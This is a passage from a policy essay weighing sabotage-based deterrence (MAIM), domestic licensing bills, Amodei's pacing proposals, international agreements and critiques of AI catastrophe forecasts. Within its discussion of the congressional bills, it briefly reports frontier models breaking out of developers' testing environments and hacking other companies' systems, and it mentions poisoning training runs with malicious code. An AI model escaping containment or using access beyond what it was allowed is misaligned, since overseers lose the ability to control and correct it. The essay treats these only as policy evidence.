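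The CNAS report does not strongly support the fear of domination either. It concludes that neither country would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might sometimes be unworkable. It also finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but doesn't guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. If both findings are right, a strike would risk a war between nuclear powers to prevent an advantage that might never materialise. Even if a strike destroyed data centres, Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned and could have copies of a finished model elsewhere.

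The arms analyst William Hartung, of the Washington-based Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how China might use them in future, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear-armed countries. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, similarly objected that the proposal uses a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and pushes technological competition towards a hot war.

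Stokes accepts that the danger of war is serious, so he and his critics disagree mainly about whether that danger rules out planning. Hartung's objection also applies beyond the American case. Any strike under MAIM would respond to what a rival might later do with a system, and anyone supporting the strike would have to show that waiting for better evidence was more dangerous than acting without it.

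### Whether the threats would work

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his confidence in each. He assumes that the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, but notes that the roles could be reversed. He adds that Russia may have even more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
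|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will restrain American development. The figures are one researcher's judgments. They also imply, though he does not spell this out, a 42% chance that China attacks effectively (0.70 × 0.60) and about a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down (0.42 × 0.40). On these numbers, two in five effective attacks would lead to a confrontation in which neither side had yet given way. This is much less comforting than the claim that fear of sabotage will keep everyone in check, although some of those confrontations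 might still end in a settlement.

Part of the difficulty is that no obvious event would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, whereas AI systems improve gradually. The most natural threshold is the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development, but researchers already use AI in their work and would use it a little more each month. A state could enlarge its data centres and training runs in steps too small to provoke anyone. Stokes likewise warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a discrete or observable event.

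Delaney offers two replies. The first is that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. The second is that a state can reveal its limits gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage that leave time to negotiate. Both replies are reasonable as accounts of deterrence, but they are less useful to a government that must decide whether an attack is justified, because a vague limit also lets the attacker decide afterwards that the rival crossed it.

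A state with poor intelligence could miss a danger or attack a harmless project. Delaney expects China to watch American companies closely, and doubts that their security is good enough to prevent this. But spying on a project is much easier than predicting how its product will affect the balance of power. A sudden advance in algorithms could also take China by surprise, since it would not require a new data centre that satellites could see.

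The opposite error, attacking over a false alarm, may be more frightening. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts an incident that CNN had reported. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The incident did not involve a rival's AI project, but software running in a data centre would be harder to assess than nuclear parts, which a boarding party can look for. A strike would also probably destroy much of the evidence. If several countries were ready to attack on their own judgment, any one of them could make this mistake.

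A threat of sabotage also gives the target a reason to hide its work. The United States might move its projects into hardened underground sites, or spread training across many smaller ones, and keep racing. Delaney replies that compute is currently very centralised, and that protecting it would take so much time and money that China might catch up. China might also plant malicious code in American training runs, or just claim to have. American commanders could then no longer trust their own systems with military tasks, and the United States would lose much of the advantage of being first.

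This reply is most convincing in the short term. If the threat lasted for years, a state would have time to build underground, where rivals would find it harder to see what it was doing, and MAIM depends on their being able to see. Delaney acknowledges that a standoff could break down if a country secretly raced to superintelligence, and thinks that its stability depends crucially on verification. Without verification, each side would be under pressure to cheat before the other did. So although MAIM is meant to work without a treaty, it needs something close to the inspections a treaty would provide.

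American leaders might dismiss the threat as a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. They could also promise severe retaliation for any attack on American soil, which might deter China from carrying out the threat. Cyberattacks are already common, but peacetime missile strikes on another power's civilian AI projects would be a drastic break with how states behave. Delaney thinks such an attack would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres fit that view, since they came during a war.

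### When states are most likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash wrote *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, an American research organisation. They draw on the general causes of preventive war to ask whether AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals.

MAIM covers only the second of these motives. A state that already had AGI might attack a close follower to keep its monopoly, and it could describe this as preventing the spread of a dangerous technology. The attack would then protect the kind of dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Outsiders might find it hard to tell it from a sincere attempt to avert a catastrophe.

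Burdette and Demelash identify variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply them to AGI. A government considering an attack has to judge how far power is likely to shift, whether an attack would stop the shift, what losses it would bring, and whether it expects to fight the rival eventually anyway. AGI makes each of these hard to judge. For instance, a strike on data centres might delay the rival by only a few months and lead to a war that lasts for years.

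They find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country to develop and adopt AGI to keep its lead. A leader who expected huge economic growth but thought other countries would soon share in it would have much less reason to attack. Even a leader who held all these beliefs might be deterred by the prospect of nuclear retaliation, or doubt that bombing would work.

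Conflict becomes more likely when governments are confident that AI will be powerful and that being first will bring a lasting advantage. A government could believe both without expecting human extinction, and even while thinking its own AI perfectly controllable. This supports the view that low estimates of the probability of catastrophe would not by themselves prevent conflict.

It also creates a problem for people who want to warn governments about AI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND study, says that telling policymakers how transformative powerful AI may be could make a preventive attack more likely, but that not telling them seems crazy. Warnings that the winner will rule the world give each side a reason to race or to strike, while warnings about loss of control at least give both sides a reason to stop together. People often deliver both warnings at once, as *Superintelligence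 Strategy* does.

### Whether a standoff is worth having

If MAIM is only one possible future, governments have to decide whether to encourage it. Delaney compares three outcomes. Threats might escalate into a nuclear war. They might instead lead to a long joint slowdown, after which the United States and China share the future. Or China might never act, leaving the United States to race alone and perhaps dominate. The right choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help developers learn to control superintelligence, and how one values an American-led future compared with a shared one.

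Whether threats are justified depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that developers have a 60% chance of keeping control of superintelligence in a race and an 80% chance after a slowdown. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a nuclear war would be as bad as losing control, that threats always lead to either war or a slowdown, and that it makes no difference which country leads afterwards. Threats are then worth making only if the chance that they cause a nuclear war is below 25%, since 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. If developers instead have a 95% chance of keeping control in a race and a 97.5% chance after a slowdown, the highest acceptable chance of war falls to about 2.6%.

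A low estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore weakens the advice much more than the prediction. A frightened state may attack anyway, but an impartial observer who thinks catastrophe unlikely has little reason to favor an attack. The limit would be higher for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks a nuclear war less bad than losing control of AI, or who particularly fears domination by one country.

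Those who favour the standoff also have to accept some odd policies. Delaney suggests that they might build data centres in remote places, tell China more about the risks, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into AI projects and disable them without missiles. Weaker cybersecurity would probably make war less likely, but it would also make the most dangerous models easier to steal, perhaps for criminals as well as rival governments. People who would rather see the United States win a race would instead harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation.

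Other writers want states to stop relying on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war, based on a very different assessment of the dangers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress.

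Resilience is a fairly good response to the fear of domination. A country that expects to survive a rival's temporary lead has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres and less to gain from striking first. But resilience does not address the fear that a superintelligence will escape everyone's control. If better-protected projects keep advancing, they could even bring that loss of control closer, and they would be harder to stop if a government later decided it had to.

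## The case for binding rules that stop short of force

Many people who tried to restrain AI developers in 2026 wanted governments to do it through ordinary law, with compulsory tests, inspectors inside laboratories and licences that officials can refuse. They think the danger justifies compulsion but do not propose sabotage or bombing, and most of their plans cover only companies in their own country.

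### Why law can act on weaker evidence

The case for binding rules without force rests largely on how much harm each policy would do if AI turned out to be harmless. Inspecting a laboratory would take some of the company's staff time and secrecy and perhaps delay its work by a few weeks, while bombing the laboratory would kill people and may start a war. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or has no idea how likely it is, can therefore still support inspection.

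Officials can also reverse a legal order faster than anyone could rebuild a destroyed data centre. The US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June 2026, and they were available again 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

American companies also have to obey American law. A regulator can enforce an order to stop through the courts, without using military force or threatening another country. Yudkowsky is right that every law ultimately rests on force, but fining an American company does not risk nuclear war.

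The burden on companies is not always small, though. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifting a regulator's order does not restore the lead a company lost while the order was in force. The argument is therefore most convincing for inspections and short waits, and gets weaker the longer a regulator withholds a licence.

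### Amodei's plan to slow the leading companies

Amodei set out his proposals for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and he thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

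He gives no figure for the risk today. He thinks lawmakers need not wait until the probability of catastrophe passes some threshold, because the law is meant to lower that probability. This also explains why he opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that careful developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible.

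His plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, it has five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test the models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
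- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

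Some critics who fear catastrophe more than Amodei does find this far too timid. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to cutting one's speed from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls even the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

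Amodei and these critics disagree mainly about whether testers can recognise a dangerous model before it does irreparable harm. If they can, slowing down gives them time to find it and the power to block training lets them act, but otherwise a waiting period only delays the harm.

Others doubt how far Anthropic will go in practice. In October *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The November essay proposes strong powers only in outline, so much will depend on the wording Anthropic supports in a bill.

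### The bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's outline. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

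These powers deal with two kinds of danger. According to the Office of Rep. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the emergency power to stop a model is for cases of "serious and immediate danger", which resembles the standard for pre-emptive force. The limits on growth are preventive. Much of the appeal of using law is that preventive regulation is routine even though preventive war is illegal.

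However, the preventive part would come late. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the licensing bill, independent organisations rather than government staff would check the models. A licence required only for release would do little about a model that escapes control while its developer is still testing it. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced their bill in July, Rep. Trahan's office said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

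The backers of these bills cite incidents and expert warnings but do not quantify the risk. Jacobs points to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Schiff writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he has heard for years about an "existential threat to humankind". In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also described the risks as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential" and asked for binding standards set by the government.

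It makes sense for politicians to rely on incidents, because a committee can investigate a model's escape but cannot check an estimate that the chance of extinction is 10%. An escape is good evidence that a company's controls have failed, which justifies sending in inspectors. It is a weaker reason to refuse a licence for the company's next model, because it gives little idea of how likely that model is to cause a catastrophe.

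### The June 2026 export controls

The US government has already used compulsion without waiting for these bills. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release and, according to Lawfare, expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei had called for mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

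Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of his own company's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Quiver's *Liccardo, Bipartisan Lawmakers Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*. Anthropic had to withdraw them. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, at first releasing it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the administration formalised a practice of government approval for new frontier models when it later cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

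It is unclear what danger the department had in mind in June or how likely it thought that danger was. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

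The action was fast, nonviolent and reversible, as supporters of legal compulsion would hope. But the public cannot tell whether it prevented serious harm or just disrupted a business for 19 days. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), the senators propose putting the process into law. They argue that clear standards would preserve the incentive to build trusted American models while still letting the government act quickly against genuine risks.

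### International proposals and what they could enforce

None of these domestic powers reaches a laboratory in another country, except perhaps by denying it technology. Several international efforts in 2026 tried to address this gap. So far they have produced requests and principles, but no means of making a government comply.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools might make an agreement possible by letting each side check that the other had slowed down. But the letter is a request to one government and obliges no one to slow down.

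On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, but did not estimate the chance of catastrophe. Independent checks could expose a country that broke its promises, but his outline includes no penalty for breaking them.

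The United States and China have gone furthest in talks, though not in commitments. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which could help keep a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has announced inspections, penalties or limits on training.

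### ControlAI's proposal for a conditional ban

The campaign group ControlAI wants international enforcement. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that the only known way to prevent extinction from superintelligence is for nobody to build it. They cite a statement in which leading researchers and company heads ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but they give no probability of extinction.

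They distinguish superintelligence itself from its "precursors", such as chips, data centres and present AI systems. A country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. But precursors have military, scientific and economic uses, so a country that gave them up while its rivals carried on would weaken itself.

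That is why they oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States. A ban would not stop companies from improving their algorithms, using the data centres they already have or building more abroad. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. A company prevented from building could spend the money it saved on finding more such improvements.

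One proposal is an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined. No government would then have to restrain itself first and hope that others followed. But a few important countries could keep the agreement from ever taking effect, and it would bind nobody in the meantime.

Once in force, the agreement ControlAI proposes would have real penalties. Countries that built data centres above a certain level could face export controls, so ControlAI would restrict data centres, though only under a shared agreement. Countries that automated too much of their economy, or put general-purpose AI in their military chain of command, could face sanctions, tariffs or embargoes. These triggers are very broad. A country might automate its factories and offices without trying to build superintelligence, and it would reasonably ask why its economic policy justified an embargo.

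Leahy and Alfour also write that countries have a "legitimate right to self-defense" against any country that pursues superintelligence. They do not specify what this permits, but it does not seem to rule out military action. Their plan relies mainly on economic pressure and leaves open the use of force if that pressure fails, much as MIRI's draft treaty does.

### What to do about a state that refuses

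Supporters of a ban backed by force think the main weakness of purely legal measures is that they may not stop development abroad. A law that every American company obeys may achieve little while another country keeps building AI, and it might even help that country take the lead.

One reply is that American companies are currently ahead, so rules that bind them cover the most advanced projects. Amodei believes the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require a licence to export certain chips (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions*).

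The American lead over China limits how long the United States can delay its own companies. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies had to wait 60 to 90 days after each of three successive models, the waits would total six to nine months, which could use up most or all of the lead. This is a worst case, because the companies could still do research with older models during each wait, and tighter chip controls might slow China too. But the United States could impose only a few such delays before it needed China to slow down as well.

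Amodei's other reply is that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. A state that refuses the rules would then face a stronger, safer rival, and other states would not have to bomb the one that refused. This defence is plausible against cyberattacks and biological weapons, because defenders can patch software or develop vaccines. It is much less reassuring against an uncontrolled superintelligence, unless the defenders have an equally capable system they can trust.

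People who want binding rules without force have to accept some risk from states that refuse to comply. This is reasonable if they think the remaining risk is small, or that a strike would probably fail or start a war. Yudkowsky thinks enforcement has to remove that risk.

### Licensing without proof of harm

Critics on the other side think even the domestic powers go too far. A company would need permission to release a product that had harmed nobody, and an official could refuse because of a danger no one has observed. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). These critics worry that large companies will help write rules they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. Limiting the plan to companies near the frontier spares most small firms, but a company trying to catch up would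 come under the rules just as it began to compete.

Having several regulators could add to the cost. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules. He warns that a patchwork of state laws would be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The new bills would let states keep stricter laws, and Amodei agrees that federal law should mostly set a minimum, because he thinks the situation is urgent. A company might then have to satisfy several regulators with different tests, which weakens the claim that legal compulsion is cheap.

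Supporters of licensing reply that developers should have to provide evidence of safety. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. For an ordinary product, a government can often wait for injuries and let the courts award damages, but that would not work after a catastrophe that left no one alive to sue. Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability but thinks it is insufficient.

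The possibility that proof of harm might come too late is a good reason not to demand it before testing a model. But it is not enough to justify refusing a licence, because an official could raise it about any sufficiently powerful model. A law could limit this discretion by stating what evidence is needed to block a model, letting the developer appeal, and making a temporary order lapse unless the regulator renews it with reasons. Otherwise, an official could turn a licensing requirement into an indefinite ban without ever explaining a refusal, and the argument that legal compulsion imposes little burden and is easy to undo would no longer apply.

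## The case against coercion based on speculative estimates

Some critics think that no published estimate of the probability of catastrophe can justify coercion, from licensing to air strikes. The fullest version of this view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They were writing about laws, such as limits on releasing AI models that anyone can download, but an estimate too unreliable to justify such a law would be far too unreliable to justify bombing a data centre. Other critics accept that the danger may be real but worry more about how governments would use the powers they gained to address it.

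### Why a forecast needs a justification

If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act before seeing their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI. Most risk figures, such as those behind insurance premiums, come from a sound method, so a number seems better founded than a vague worry even when it is a guess.

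A forecast used to justify a law needs an explanation, because people cannot ignore the law as they can ignore someone's odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the people affected, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* raises a similar objection to forecasts that look more than a decade ahead and depend on several assumptions. It compares AI regulation with limits on free speech, which states impose when a speaker intends to incite violence.

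A strict reading of the principle would rule out much ordinary legislation, since reasonable people dispute the beliefs behind most economic policy. The principle is more plausible if it requires better reasons for heavier burdens. A government would then need only modest reasons to send inspectors into a company for a week, but to bomb a foreign data centre it would need reasons it could give to the families of the people inside, who had no vote in its decisions.

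A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past frequencies, modelling how the event would come about, or asking for trust in expert judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for human extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these indicates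 whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe present systems rather than the future ones people fear, so the lack of a reference class doesn't support optimists.

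Estimates of asteroid risk rest on a good model of how the catastrophe would happen. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. With data from nuclear tests and some physics, they can also work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs as much as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates. Even if it is correct, it helps predict only when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

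The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons forecasters wrote down in a large 2022 tournament and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. Forecasters suggested, for example, that an AI might persuade people to let it run critical systems, cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or leave for space without harming humans.

A good record might still earn a forecaster some trust, but judges using ordinary scoring would not detect someone who exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose an accurate forecaster always gives the true probability, and a cautious one does the same but never goes below 1%. The cautious forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Yet judges using the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, would need about a hundred million forecasts from each before they could be 95% confident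 of seeing the accurate forecaster ahead.

This objection is very strong against estimates near 1%, but weaker against the 10% or more that supporters of a ban usually cite. By the same formula, it would take about 10,000 forecasts to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%. That is still more forecasts than most people ever make, and skill at predicting elections might not carry over to an unprecedented event.

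Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess too high than too low. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but set them aside because the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who has to make the argument, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

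They favour government policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made a forecast of their own. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a rival species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restated the thesis and announced a book for 2027. In 2024 they could demand reasons from forecasters without making any forecast themselves, but the claim that AI will remain a normal technology is a prediction. They now have to defend it, and a government that relied on it would owe its citizens the same kind of explanation.

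### How far the estimates disagree

The 2022 tournament ran from June to October, ending just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, together with specialists in various dangers. Participants had months to debate and a financial incentive to persuade each other, yet few changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

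The organisers then tried a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from broader differences in worldview, which helps explain why more discussion of AI did not remove it.

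A much larger survey in October 2023 asked 2,778 AI researchers several versions of the extinction question. The 1,321 who answered the version about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Scher and colleagues cite a different result, that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

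Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that critics objected to how the survey framed its questions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. The survey's lead author replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings of the method had led people to underrate it.

Both exercises are now dated. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leaps in autonomy, hacking ability and AI research within a single year. The newest large panel, covered in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, is more useful. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered a narrower kind of catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

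| When | Who | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

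The 2026 figures are not estimates of extinction, so quoting the 10% as one exaggerates what the panel predicted. They also don't clearly show that experts have become more worried. The 2022 tournament also asked about AI killing a tenth of humanity, and its AI experts gave a median of 12% by 2100, compared with about 2% for the superforecasters. The panels had different members, so the comparison is rough.

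The higher of the two 2026 estimates looks more relevant. In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Progress has outpaced the panel's expectations. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

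The same survey shows that evidence can bring forecasters closer together. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, mainly because the superforecasters raised their estimates. The experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank at the same level as electricity and a 35% chance that it would rank higher. But forecasters who agree about AI's impact may still disagree about the probability of extinction.

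Individual estimates vary even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites higher estimates of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so his estimate would no longer apply if governments regulated AI.

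Estimates also depend on who is asked and how. The audience at a public event at Harvard on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers in 2023. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, existential threats were not a main concern. This finding does not contradict the surveys that asked for probabilities, because a researcher who worries most about misinformation might still see a 5% chance of extinction.

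Field found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that how much they know partly explains their disagreement. People who fear catastrophe can cite this as a reason to discount low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the people who study the subject are those who were already worried. The number of experts on each side therefore can't settle the disagreement.

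*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is considerable support for restraint, but a researcher can favour a slowdown without wanting governments to bomb companies that refuse.

### Powers that outlast the danger

Another objection would hold even if the estimates were sound. Governments that gain exceptional powers during an emergency often keep them, and may use them for other purposes. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government took on new powers in both world wars and the Great Depression, and gave up only some of them afterwards.

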